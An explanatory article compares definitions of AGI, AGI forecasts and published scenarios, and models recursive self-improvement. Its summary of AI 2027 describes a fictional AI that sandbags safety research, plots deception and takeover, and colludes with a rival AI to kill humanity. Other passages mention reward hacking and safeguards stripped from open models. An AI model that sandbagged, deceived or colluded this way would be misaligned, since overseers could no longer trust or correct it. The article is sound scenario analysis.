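# What a transition to artificial general intelligence could look like, and why even industry insiders are unsure

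## What AGI means and what a forecast of it predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most or all intellectual work at or above human level. People disagree about how much work "most" covers, which humans to compare the AI with, and how to test for it, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies all three. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

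In the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines used the term AGI for their work. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked that way was considered "a nutcase". Goertzel and others expected machines to go well past human level, which he calls an arbitrary point. Since business leaders took up the term, many speakers have confused generality, the range of tasks a system can do, with level, how well it does them. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

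### What AI could do by December 2026

The systems at issue are large language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. To do this well, a network has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write software and work through problems. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or control of a mouse and keyboard, to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one.

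In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, took the proof as a sign that AI can work through open problems once someone has formalised them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the ability to operate ordinary software, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

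The same systems failed at some tasks that people can do. ARC-AGI-3, one of the foundation's tests, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, and people can solve all of them. In the December 4, 2026 results, the best model under the foundation's standard conditions, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 81.2%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. Researchers call this uneven profile jagged, and it is the main reason definitions of AGI that once seemed interchangeable now lead to different conclusions.

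### The rival definitions

The loosest definition of AGI requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks language is a special task because a system that has mastered it can take on an open-ended range of others. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, answers that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet and would learn better from far less data. Agüera y Arcas is judging what a finished model can do, which is what matters to an employer with a fixed list of tasks. Bach's concern is how a system learns, which matters more when the work is new and there is little to train on.

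OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition, in which AGI performs most economically valuable work "at or above human level". (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the human team directed, checked and revised it.) OpenAI's definition is stricter because it requires the system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people rather than just match them. An AI that matched the average accountant but needed a person to approve each step could meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's. Neither definition specifies which tasks count. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026),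 Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the AI.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, this meant AI that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person in them. Sarma and colleagues also use the label for machines that outperform humans at every task. That is a much harder standard, since a system could match the typical lawyer, nurse and programmer and still do worse than people at thousands of specific tasks. Readers therefore can't interpret an HLMI date without knowing which question the respondents answered.

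Forecasters Ryan Greenblatt and, later, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues use the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI" for a system that is at least as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. Such a system could automate almost all remote desk work, given enough computing power.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a different approach in 2025, defining AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted psychologists' tests of human intelligence to give AI models a percentage score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scores are now out of date, but the pattern behind them is still instructive. The models had severe gaps in basic faculties,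 especially long-term memory, that their strengths elsewhere could not make up for.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, replaces the single threshold for AGI with five levels of performance: "emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". It separately classifies systems as narrow or general, and rates their autonomy on another scale. Instead of asking whether a system is AGI, this scheme lets us ask better questions: how well it performs, over what range of tasks, and how much it does unsupervised.

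### One model, several verdicts

The launch of GPT-6 Astra raised the question of whether a current model met these definitions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He was more direct with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). According to a Chinese account of the interview by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, he also said that most people would recognise AGI somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. Within days, Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported the same claim from Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot pointed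 to his commercial interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points this out and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of AGI. The paper starts from the premise that no test for AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

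Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, because Astra had two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test has 135 environments. In each, a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. To play, a language model needs a harness, the software that passes it each new screen and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses the foundation used differ. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

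The two headline scores also came from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the same setting the gap is sometimes wider:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

The gap between Astra's scores with and without the adapter shows that a score belongs to a model together with its surrounding software. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in its title, because the same model produced both scores. The adapter is arguably the fairer setting for comparing the model with people, since a human player also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. For comparing companies, the Standard harness is fairer because every model gets the same aid. The gap remained in December, when the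 successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it.

Even a score of 100% would not settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Within the test, Astra did very well by that standard, needing fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out much else. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, where a model has no automatic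 way to check whether it has succeeded.

Set against each definition in turn, the public evidence from the launch gives these verdicts:

| Definition of AGI | What bears on it | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level | Handles an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, and so were the models of 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 but 41.4% on AutomationBench; no GDPval score at launch | Unproven |
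| HLMI: equals a typical human in most professions | The same results, with no test across most professions | Unproven |
| Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 97.6% in mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work | Very unlikely |
| Ten cognitive domains | Needs results in every domain, including long-term memory | Unproven |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Very efficient in 135 puzzle environments | Promising, but only within the test |
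| DeepMind's levels | General, with performance that varies greatly by task | A grade for each kind of task, with no single yes or no |

EconoTimes noticed that OpenAI's announcement of Astra left out a GDPval score, which is the omission that matters most for judging the model against OpenAI's charter. GDPval consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, so it is closer to OpenAI's own definition of AGI than any puzzle game. A good score would not have proved the claim either, since a job is more than a set of separate tasks, but it would have been relevant evidence.

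### Three stages, three dates

Even after defining AGI, a forecaster has to say which event the predicted date refers to. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability begins when a system with the specified ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and ways of working include that ability. Transformation starts when the effects can be measured on a large scale, in productivity, employment, national security or the balance of power between states.

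A small example of the first two came in the autumn of 2026. Within days of Huang's statement, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The ability to produce the proof therefore existed inside the company while its customers were using a weaker system. Outsiders could have underestimated the state of the art by judging it from the product on sale, or confused the two models by crediting Astra with the proof.

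The gap between deployment and transformation can be far longer. After American factories first adopted electric power, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and capable AI might help speed its own adoption, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the old delays will repeat.

In their example of how the stages cause confusion, an AI researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both predictions could be correct. Suppose that in 2030 a company finishes a system that meets the charter's definition. The researcher is then right, even if only the company's staff can use it. Suppose also that security testing and legal questions delay general release until 2032, and that employers then spend years rebuilding their procedures, settling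 who is liable for mistakes and replacing people mostly as they retire. If employment figures first show a large change in 2045, the economist is right too. The two would disagree only if the researcher also expected rapid adoption, or if the economist also doubted that the system would exist by 2030.

The most common mistake with such forecasts is to read a date for one stage as a date for another, and it does harm in both directions. A labour ministry that takes "AGI by 2030" as a date for mass unemployment may spend its money too early and on the wrong people. A security agency that takes "no effect on jobs until 2045" as a date for the technology may leave itself undefended for fifteen years. It could be exposed even before AGI arrives, because AI that falls short of every definition of AGI can still be dangerous in the hands of a hacker or someone working with pathogens. In policy exercises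 in 2024, participants recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

The same shift can go unnoticed in survey questions. When researchers answered a question about the "full automation of labor", which involves deployment as well as ability, their median date was 69 years later than the one they gave for HLMI. By contrast, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where large numbers of people post predictions, need questions with checkable answers, so they choose narrow targets. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

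A forecast is a claim with a date or a probability that people can later check against events. To turn "AGI by 2030" into a forecast, a reader has to add the definition, the stage, the probability and the evidence that would decide it. For example, someone could forecast a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 some company will have a system, whether or not it is on sale, that independent testers find better than experienced workers at most tasks in at least 30 of GDPval's 44 occupations. These numbers are only illustrative, but writing them down lets readers object to each one. When speakers give only a date, their profession suggests which stage they mean, since AI researchers usually mean capability and economists usually mean transformation.

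## The main scenarios, side by side

Even a precise forecast, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, doesn't describe what the world would be like afterwards. Writers try to do that with scenarios. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible course of events, not necessarily the one its author thinks most likely.

The physicist Max Tegmark made an early list of scenarios in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence. In one, people keep the AI locked up and put it to work. In another, an AI governs everyone as a benevolent dictator, and in a third it keeps a few humans alive much as a zoo keeps animals. The list is useful for Tegmark's purpose, which was to get readers to think about which future they would prefer. He wrote much less about how the world would reach any of these futures, which more recent writers have tried to explain.

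### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the team's material into a story. US vice president JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

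AI 2027 aims for accuracy. The team wrote the first period, then what they thought would most likely happen next, and so on until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. For the early chapters they mostly extended existing trends. The testing group METR had found that the length of coding tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. There is no such trend for how governments behave, so the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame in which participants play the main actors. More than 100 people commented on the work.

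The plot depends on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, and AI 2027 tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Overall progress speeds up by less, because better algorithms account for only about half of it and the supply of computing power grows at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve about five times faster.

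Meanwhile China brings its AI companies together under state direction, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which programs better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments still need scarce computing power. The public gets no version of Agent-3 until July, when OpenBrain releases a smaller one.

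Agent-4 arrives in September and is misaligned, which means it pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI 2027 attributes this to how OpenBrain trains it. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable subjects, the process can't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest. The company's researchers then find that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been deliberately doing that research badly. Tools that read its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. This evidence is not proof, and the leading Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After someone leaks a memo to the press, a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story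 branches on that decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is a superb adviser and lobbyist, and officials give it more and more authority because its advice is good and nothing has gone wrong. By mid-2028 it is transforming the economy. American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own government to build up robot industries and weapons, and in 2029 they offer peace through a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. It is a bargain between two misaligned systems, though both governments think it will serve their nations. In 2030 it kills nearly all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion.

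In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, and outside experts question isolated copies separately. Their stories contradict one another, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English, so people can see when it is plotting. Progress is slower as a result, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached. To stay ahead of China, the president transfers five rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Later versions are aligned, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028. China's AI is still misaligned and secretly betrays its own government. By 2030 there are cures for many diseases, a basic income and a world government that the United States effectively controls.

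In *AI 2027*, two people changing their votes make the difference between extinction and abundance. The race ending was written first, as the more plausible continuation. The other ending is an attempt to find the likeliest way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. *AI 2027* recommends neither. Even in the happier ending, a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in history, and the outcome relies on Agent-4 not resisting shutdown. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant in which two rivals are just one month behind OpenBrain, questions whether the company would shut Agent-4 down so easily.

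The title AI 2027 has caused some confusion about dates. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of existing, were somewhat later. They also thought the progress from a competent AI research engineer to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. The later section on past forecasts compares the scenario's early chapters with real events.

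### AI 2040: Plan A

Fifteen months later the same group published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal in the form of a story. It describes "Plan A", in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, which problems the plan is meant to solve, in order of priority: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons.

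In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options. From fastest to slowest, they are:

- Plan D, the default: race ahead at full speed.
- Plan C: slow down a little for safety while staying ahead of China. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, so this buys a few months at most.
- Plan B: do the same, and also slow China down against its will. The mildest means are strict export controls, and the most extreme are military strikes on data centres.
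- Plan A: agree with China on a slowdown that each side can verify, and continue cautiously.
- Plan S: shut it all down.

The winner chooses Plan A, and the two countries reach a deal in 2029. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes how this would work. The governments first take joint control of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Next they track down existing chips through sales records and by looking for huge data centres, and the project estimates they would find 98.5%. Those chips go into licensed data centres that auditors from the other country can inspect.

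Research in these centres is public. Companies have to publish how they train their models and can keep secret only the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Ordinary customers' conversations stay private because separate data centres handle them, where the connections between chips are too slow for efficient training. Kokotajlo expects this openness to let each government check that the other is following the rules, let outside scientists examine training methods for dangers, and let companies in other countries catch up, so that no one country has a monopoly.

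A slowdown also creates a danger, because the world keeps building data centres while the deal lasts and might end up with 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times faster. If the deal then collapsed, the new race would be far quicker than the one it had prevented. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the countries build new data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down.

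The project also doesn't want the delay to last too long, because arms treaties tend to lapse and better chips would eventually let small groups train dangerous models. A country could also secretly use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, though the project calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which each round of self-improvement comes faster than the one before. So in the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared limit on capability step by step, and in the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the greatest human experts. They keep these AIs in sealed data centres and set them to work on alignment, among other things.

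Even so, life outside the data centres changes enormously. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Around 2040, shortly before superintelligence is developed, researchers become confident that the AIs are aligned, and governments then give the AIs the final say over things such as nuclear weapons. People continue to run day-to-day policy.

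Critics have mostly objected to the plan's politics. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan treats the countries that would host the vulnerable data centres, such as Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations with no will of their own. Friedman also thinks that easily destroyed data centres could make a crisis worse, since each side might strike early or react to a false alarm. Csaba Tóth, a reader commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, asked why the US government would leave the AI companies in private hands when it had the legal power to take them over and believed superintelligence was near.

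The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts the effects that would follow. So Tóth's point, that Washington would probably do something else, is a reason to doubt that anyone will try Plan A. Friedman's point about early strikes is more damaging, because it concerns what would happen if someone did. *Additional research for Plan A* also reports disagreement within the AI Futures Project team about secret AI projects, and says that substantial uncertainty remains. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to have nothing important happen before the China deal, and that he would now expect serious American regulation to come first. One reason he gave, in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

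### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

Both of those stories assume that AI will soon automate AI research. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wanted policymakers to consider what happens if it doesn't. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. The team built them from two main questions: whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many actors develop advanced AI. CFG staff drafted the scenarios, and independent experts gave structured feedback. The team chose plausible scenarios that differed from one another so that officials could test a policy against all five.

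In "Plateau", companies run out of high-quality text to train on. They turn to training by trial and error, with software grading the results, but the models learn to get high grades without mastering the task. Investors lose patience, and by late 2026 progress has largely stalled. Developers concentrate on small, cheap models that run on a phone and suit particular languages or trades. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, carries out one last, enormous training run.

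If the run disappoints, the result is "A bright winter". AI shares crash, and many start-ups close or turn to consulting. But people keep using the coding assistants, research tools and companions they already have, doctors learn to check AI's diagnoses, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool that nearly everyone can use. If the run succeeds, the result is "Decentralised mayhem". A rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 a research collective has removed its safeguards. Hackers use the uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of very large models, but copies are already online and the ban doesn't remove them.

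The "Plateau" scenario was wrong about 2026. AI kept improving late in the year, when the scenario predicted a stall, and by December GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a stronger successor. Progress could still level off later. The scenario also assumes that firms need years to work AI into complicated business processes, and that assumption doesn't depend on a plateau.

In "Big AI", agents transform whole sectors but still need human supervision. A series of deepfake crises leads the United States to restrict openly available models in 2027, and a handful of companies end up running the AI that most people use to work, shop and communicate. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth while human workers fall behind. In the other, the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. In both endings, people still control the AI systems, and the problems come from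 who owns them.

### Machines of Loving Grace

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the fullest account of a good outcome in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each working faster than a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

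He then considers how much these geniuses could achieve, given that intelligence can't speed everything up. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run, some data doesn't exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly. Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that these obstacles would leave it mostly unchanged. He estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That would mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

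He is less sure about everything else. He hopes for very fast growth in poor countries but sees a risk that corruption and weak institutions would get in the way. He finds no strong reason to think AI naturally favours democracy or peace, so he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. He offers only a few possibilities, including a large basic income, for how people would support themselves once AI can do everything more cheaply.

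Amodei meant the essay to show what is worth working towards if the dangers can be overcome. It doesn't explain how companies align the geniuses or stop someone from seizing control of them, so readers can't use it to judge how likely the good outcome is. Its most useful part is the reasoning about delays. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, new medicines arrive every week within months of superintelligence. Amodei's systems are less extreme, but he also takes the time needed for experiments and trials more seriously.

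### What the scenarios disagree about

These works have different purposes, so they can fail in different ways. *AI 2027* is a prediction, so events can prove it wrong. Plan A is a recommendation, so it won't be refuted if the United States and China never make a deal, but it might be by a good argument that the deal would lead to war. The five CFG scenarios would fail their users if the future fell outside all of them. Amodei's essay describes what could happen if things go well, and evidence that medical research can't move so fast would count against it. A common mistake is to report a recommendation as a prediction, for example by saying that the AI Futures Project now predicts superintelligence in 2040.

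Setting the scenarios against the same questions makes it easier to see where they part ways:

| Scenario | How fast AI improves | How fast it spreads | Who owns the systems | Do humans stay in control? | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | From superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months of 2027 | Very fast from 2028 | One American company and one Chinese project | No | Back the national leader, then defer to its AI |
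| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Superintelligence in April 2028 | Very fast from 2028 | One merged American project and one Chinese project | A small American group does; China loses control | Pool the companies' computing power, then sign a treaty |
| Plan A | Held back by agreement; superintelligence in 2040 | Very fast in the 2030s, with the economy doubling about every year | Many companies in several countries | Yes, but AIs get the final say on some matters in 2040 | Verify a joint slowdown and pay a dividend |
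| Plateau | Stalls by late 2026; resumes in one ending | Gradually, over years | Many firms, with open models widely available | Yes, though criminals misuse it in one ending | Invest in Europe; ban large open models in one ending |
| Big AI | Fast enough for capable agents that need supervision | Fast, across work and daily life | A few dominant companies | Yes, but a few firms hold much of the power | Restrict open models |
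| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Possibly "powerful AI" from 2026 | Five to ten years for a century of medicine | AI companies, mainly in democracies | Assumed | Form a coalition of democracies and share the benefits |

The table shows that the race ending and Plan A come from people with similar views of the technology. Both scenarios assume that AI can improve itself very quickly, but they differ in what governments do about it. "Plateau" differs from them in the column on improvement, and other writers differ in later columns. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will take decades to spread, while "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is a story in which AI works well and causes an economic slump. The next four sections test these assumptions in turn, covering the speed of improvement, diffusion, economic effects and power.

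### Why a detailed story is less likely than it feels

The probability that a whole scenario comes true is the probability of its first step, multiplied by that of the second step given the first, and so on. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80% likely. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Adding an eleventh step at 80% would bring it below 9%.

Detail makes a scenario seem more likely to readers, even though it makes the scenario less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be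 right, because relations could also break down without an invasion. The invasion made the story easier to picture, as a theft of model weights or a 6–4 committee vote can in a story about AI.

The 11% figure is also easy to misuse. The steps in a scenario are seldom independent, since a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to set up an oversight committee is also more likely to tighten security and talk to China. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine becomes 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 50% chance. An ending also doesn't need every step in its story. The race ending could happen without Chinese spies stealing Agent-2, but it couldn't happen if OpenBrain's training methods reliably produced honest AI. If only four of the ten steps were essential, at 80% each and independent, their joint probability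 would be about 41%. There may also be routes to the same ending that the scenario leaves out. A reader who wants to know how likely the ending is would therefore do better to estimate only the steps it requires.

The AI Futures Project accepts that its scenario is one future among many. It defends the detail on the grounds that vague claims about the future are hard to check and vague plans are hard to criticise. Under its method, "scenario scrutiny", anyone proposing a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. The group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. Kokotajlo applies the same standard to people without a plan, and wants those who expect society to muddle through to describe how that would happen.

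Writing scenarios is useful because working through the details can reveal problems, although it doesn't make any particular scenario more probable. "Slow down together with China" sounds sensible as a slogan, but someone has to work through the years that follow to see that a broken deal could leave the world with a hundred times the computing power and a faster race. A security official who thinks the full story of *AI 2027* is unlikely can still take the theft of Agent-2 as a reason to check how well companies guard their models. The method works best when critics do some of the writing, because a team can easily overlook the same weak step in every draft. Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited critics to write their own versions, branching off wherever they thought the story first went wrong, and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

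## Estimating how fast AI would improve once it does AI research

In *AI 2027*, AI research runs about 50 times faster than normal by September 2027, while in CFG's "Plateau", progress has already stalled by then. Much of the difference comes from how strong each team assumed recursive self-improvement would be.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and asks what the "self" refers to. With today's models, it is a whole company. A language model writes code, runs experiments and checks results for the people who train its successor,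 rather than rewriting itself. The successor then does a larger share of the same work.

Good's argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, each generation takes longer than the last and there is no intelligence explosion. A company's claim to have achieved "recursive self-improvement" wouldn't settle whether one will happen, because people define the term very differently, as two METR economists (2026) point out. The company may mean only that its models help with research, which is already true, or it may mean that progress would keep accelerating without any people.

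### The number r

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, express the strength of the loop as a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips, and it rises when researchers find better ways to train or run models. Cumulative research effort is all the research anyone has done so far.

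Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays the same, and r is 0.5. Cumulative research effort then has to double twice for efficiency to double once. If the work so far comes to 1 unit, the next doubling of efficiency takes 3 units (from 1 to 4) and the one after that takes 12 (from 4 to 16). Each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, but the same chips do research twice as fast because efficiency has doubled. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows down.

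If r is 2, cumulative effort has to rise only 1.41-fold (the square root of 2) for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. The work is done twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long, and progress speeds up. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last and 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. When r is 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel out, so every doubling takes the same time.

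If the first doubling takes a year, which is only an illustration, the next four go like this:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2 years 10 months |

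Progress speeds up only gradually when r is slightly above 1, though people often take any r above 1 to mean a sudden jump to superintelligence. At r = 1.2 the process counts as an intelligence explosion, but efficiency has to double six times before the doubling time halves. At r = 2 the doubling time shrinks so quickly that, according to the formula, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. That can't happen, because there is a limit to how much work a chip can do. So r has to fall eventually, but the model doesn't predict when.

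It leaves out several other things. While people still do part of the research, doubling the AI's efficiency less than doubles the total research effort. Twice as many researchers working at once may also get less than twice as much done, since some will duplicate each other's work. Training a new model takes time no matter how good the ideas are, and a compulsory wait between generations, like the one Amodei proposes in "We Must Pace the Frontier", would add more time. The number of chips isn't fixed in practice, so AI would keep improving for a while even with a low r. Finally, more copies of a mediocre researcher may never produce what one excellent researcher would.

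### Whether computing power would stop the loop

The most serious objection to the simple model is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no new chips, most of them would be waiting to test their ideas. This is why, in *AI 2027*, Agent-3's huge workforce speeds up research by much less than its size would suggest.

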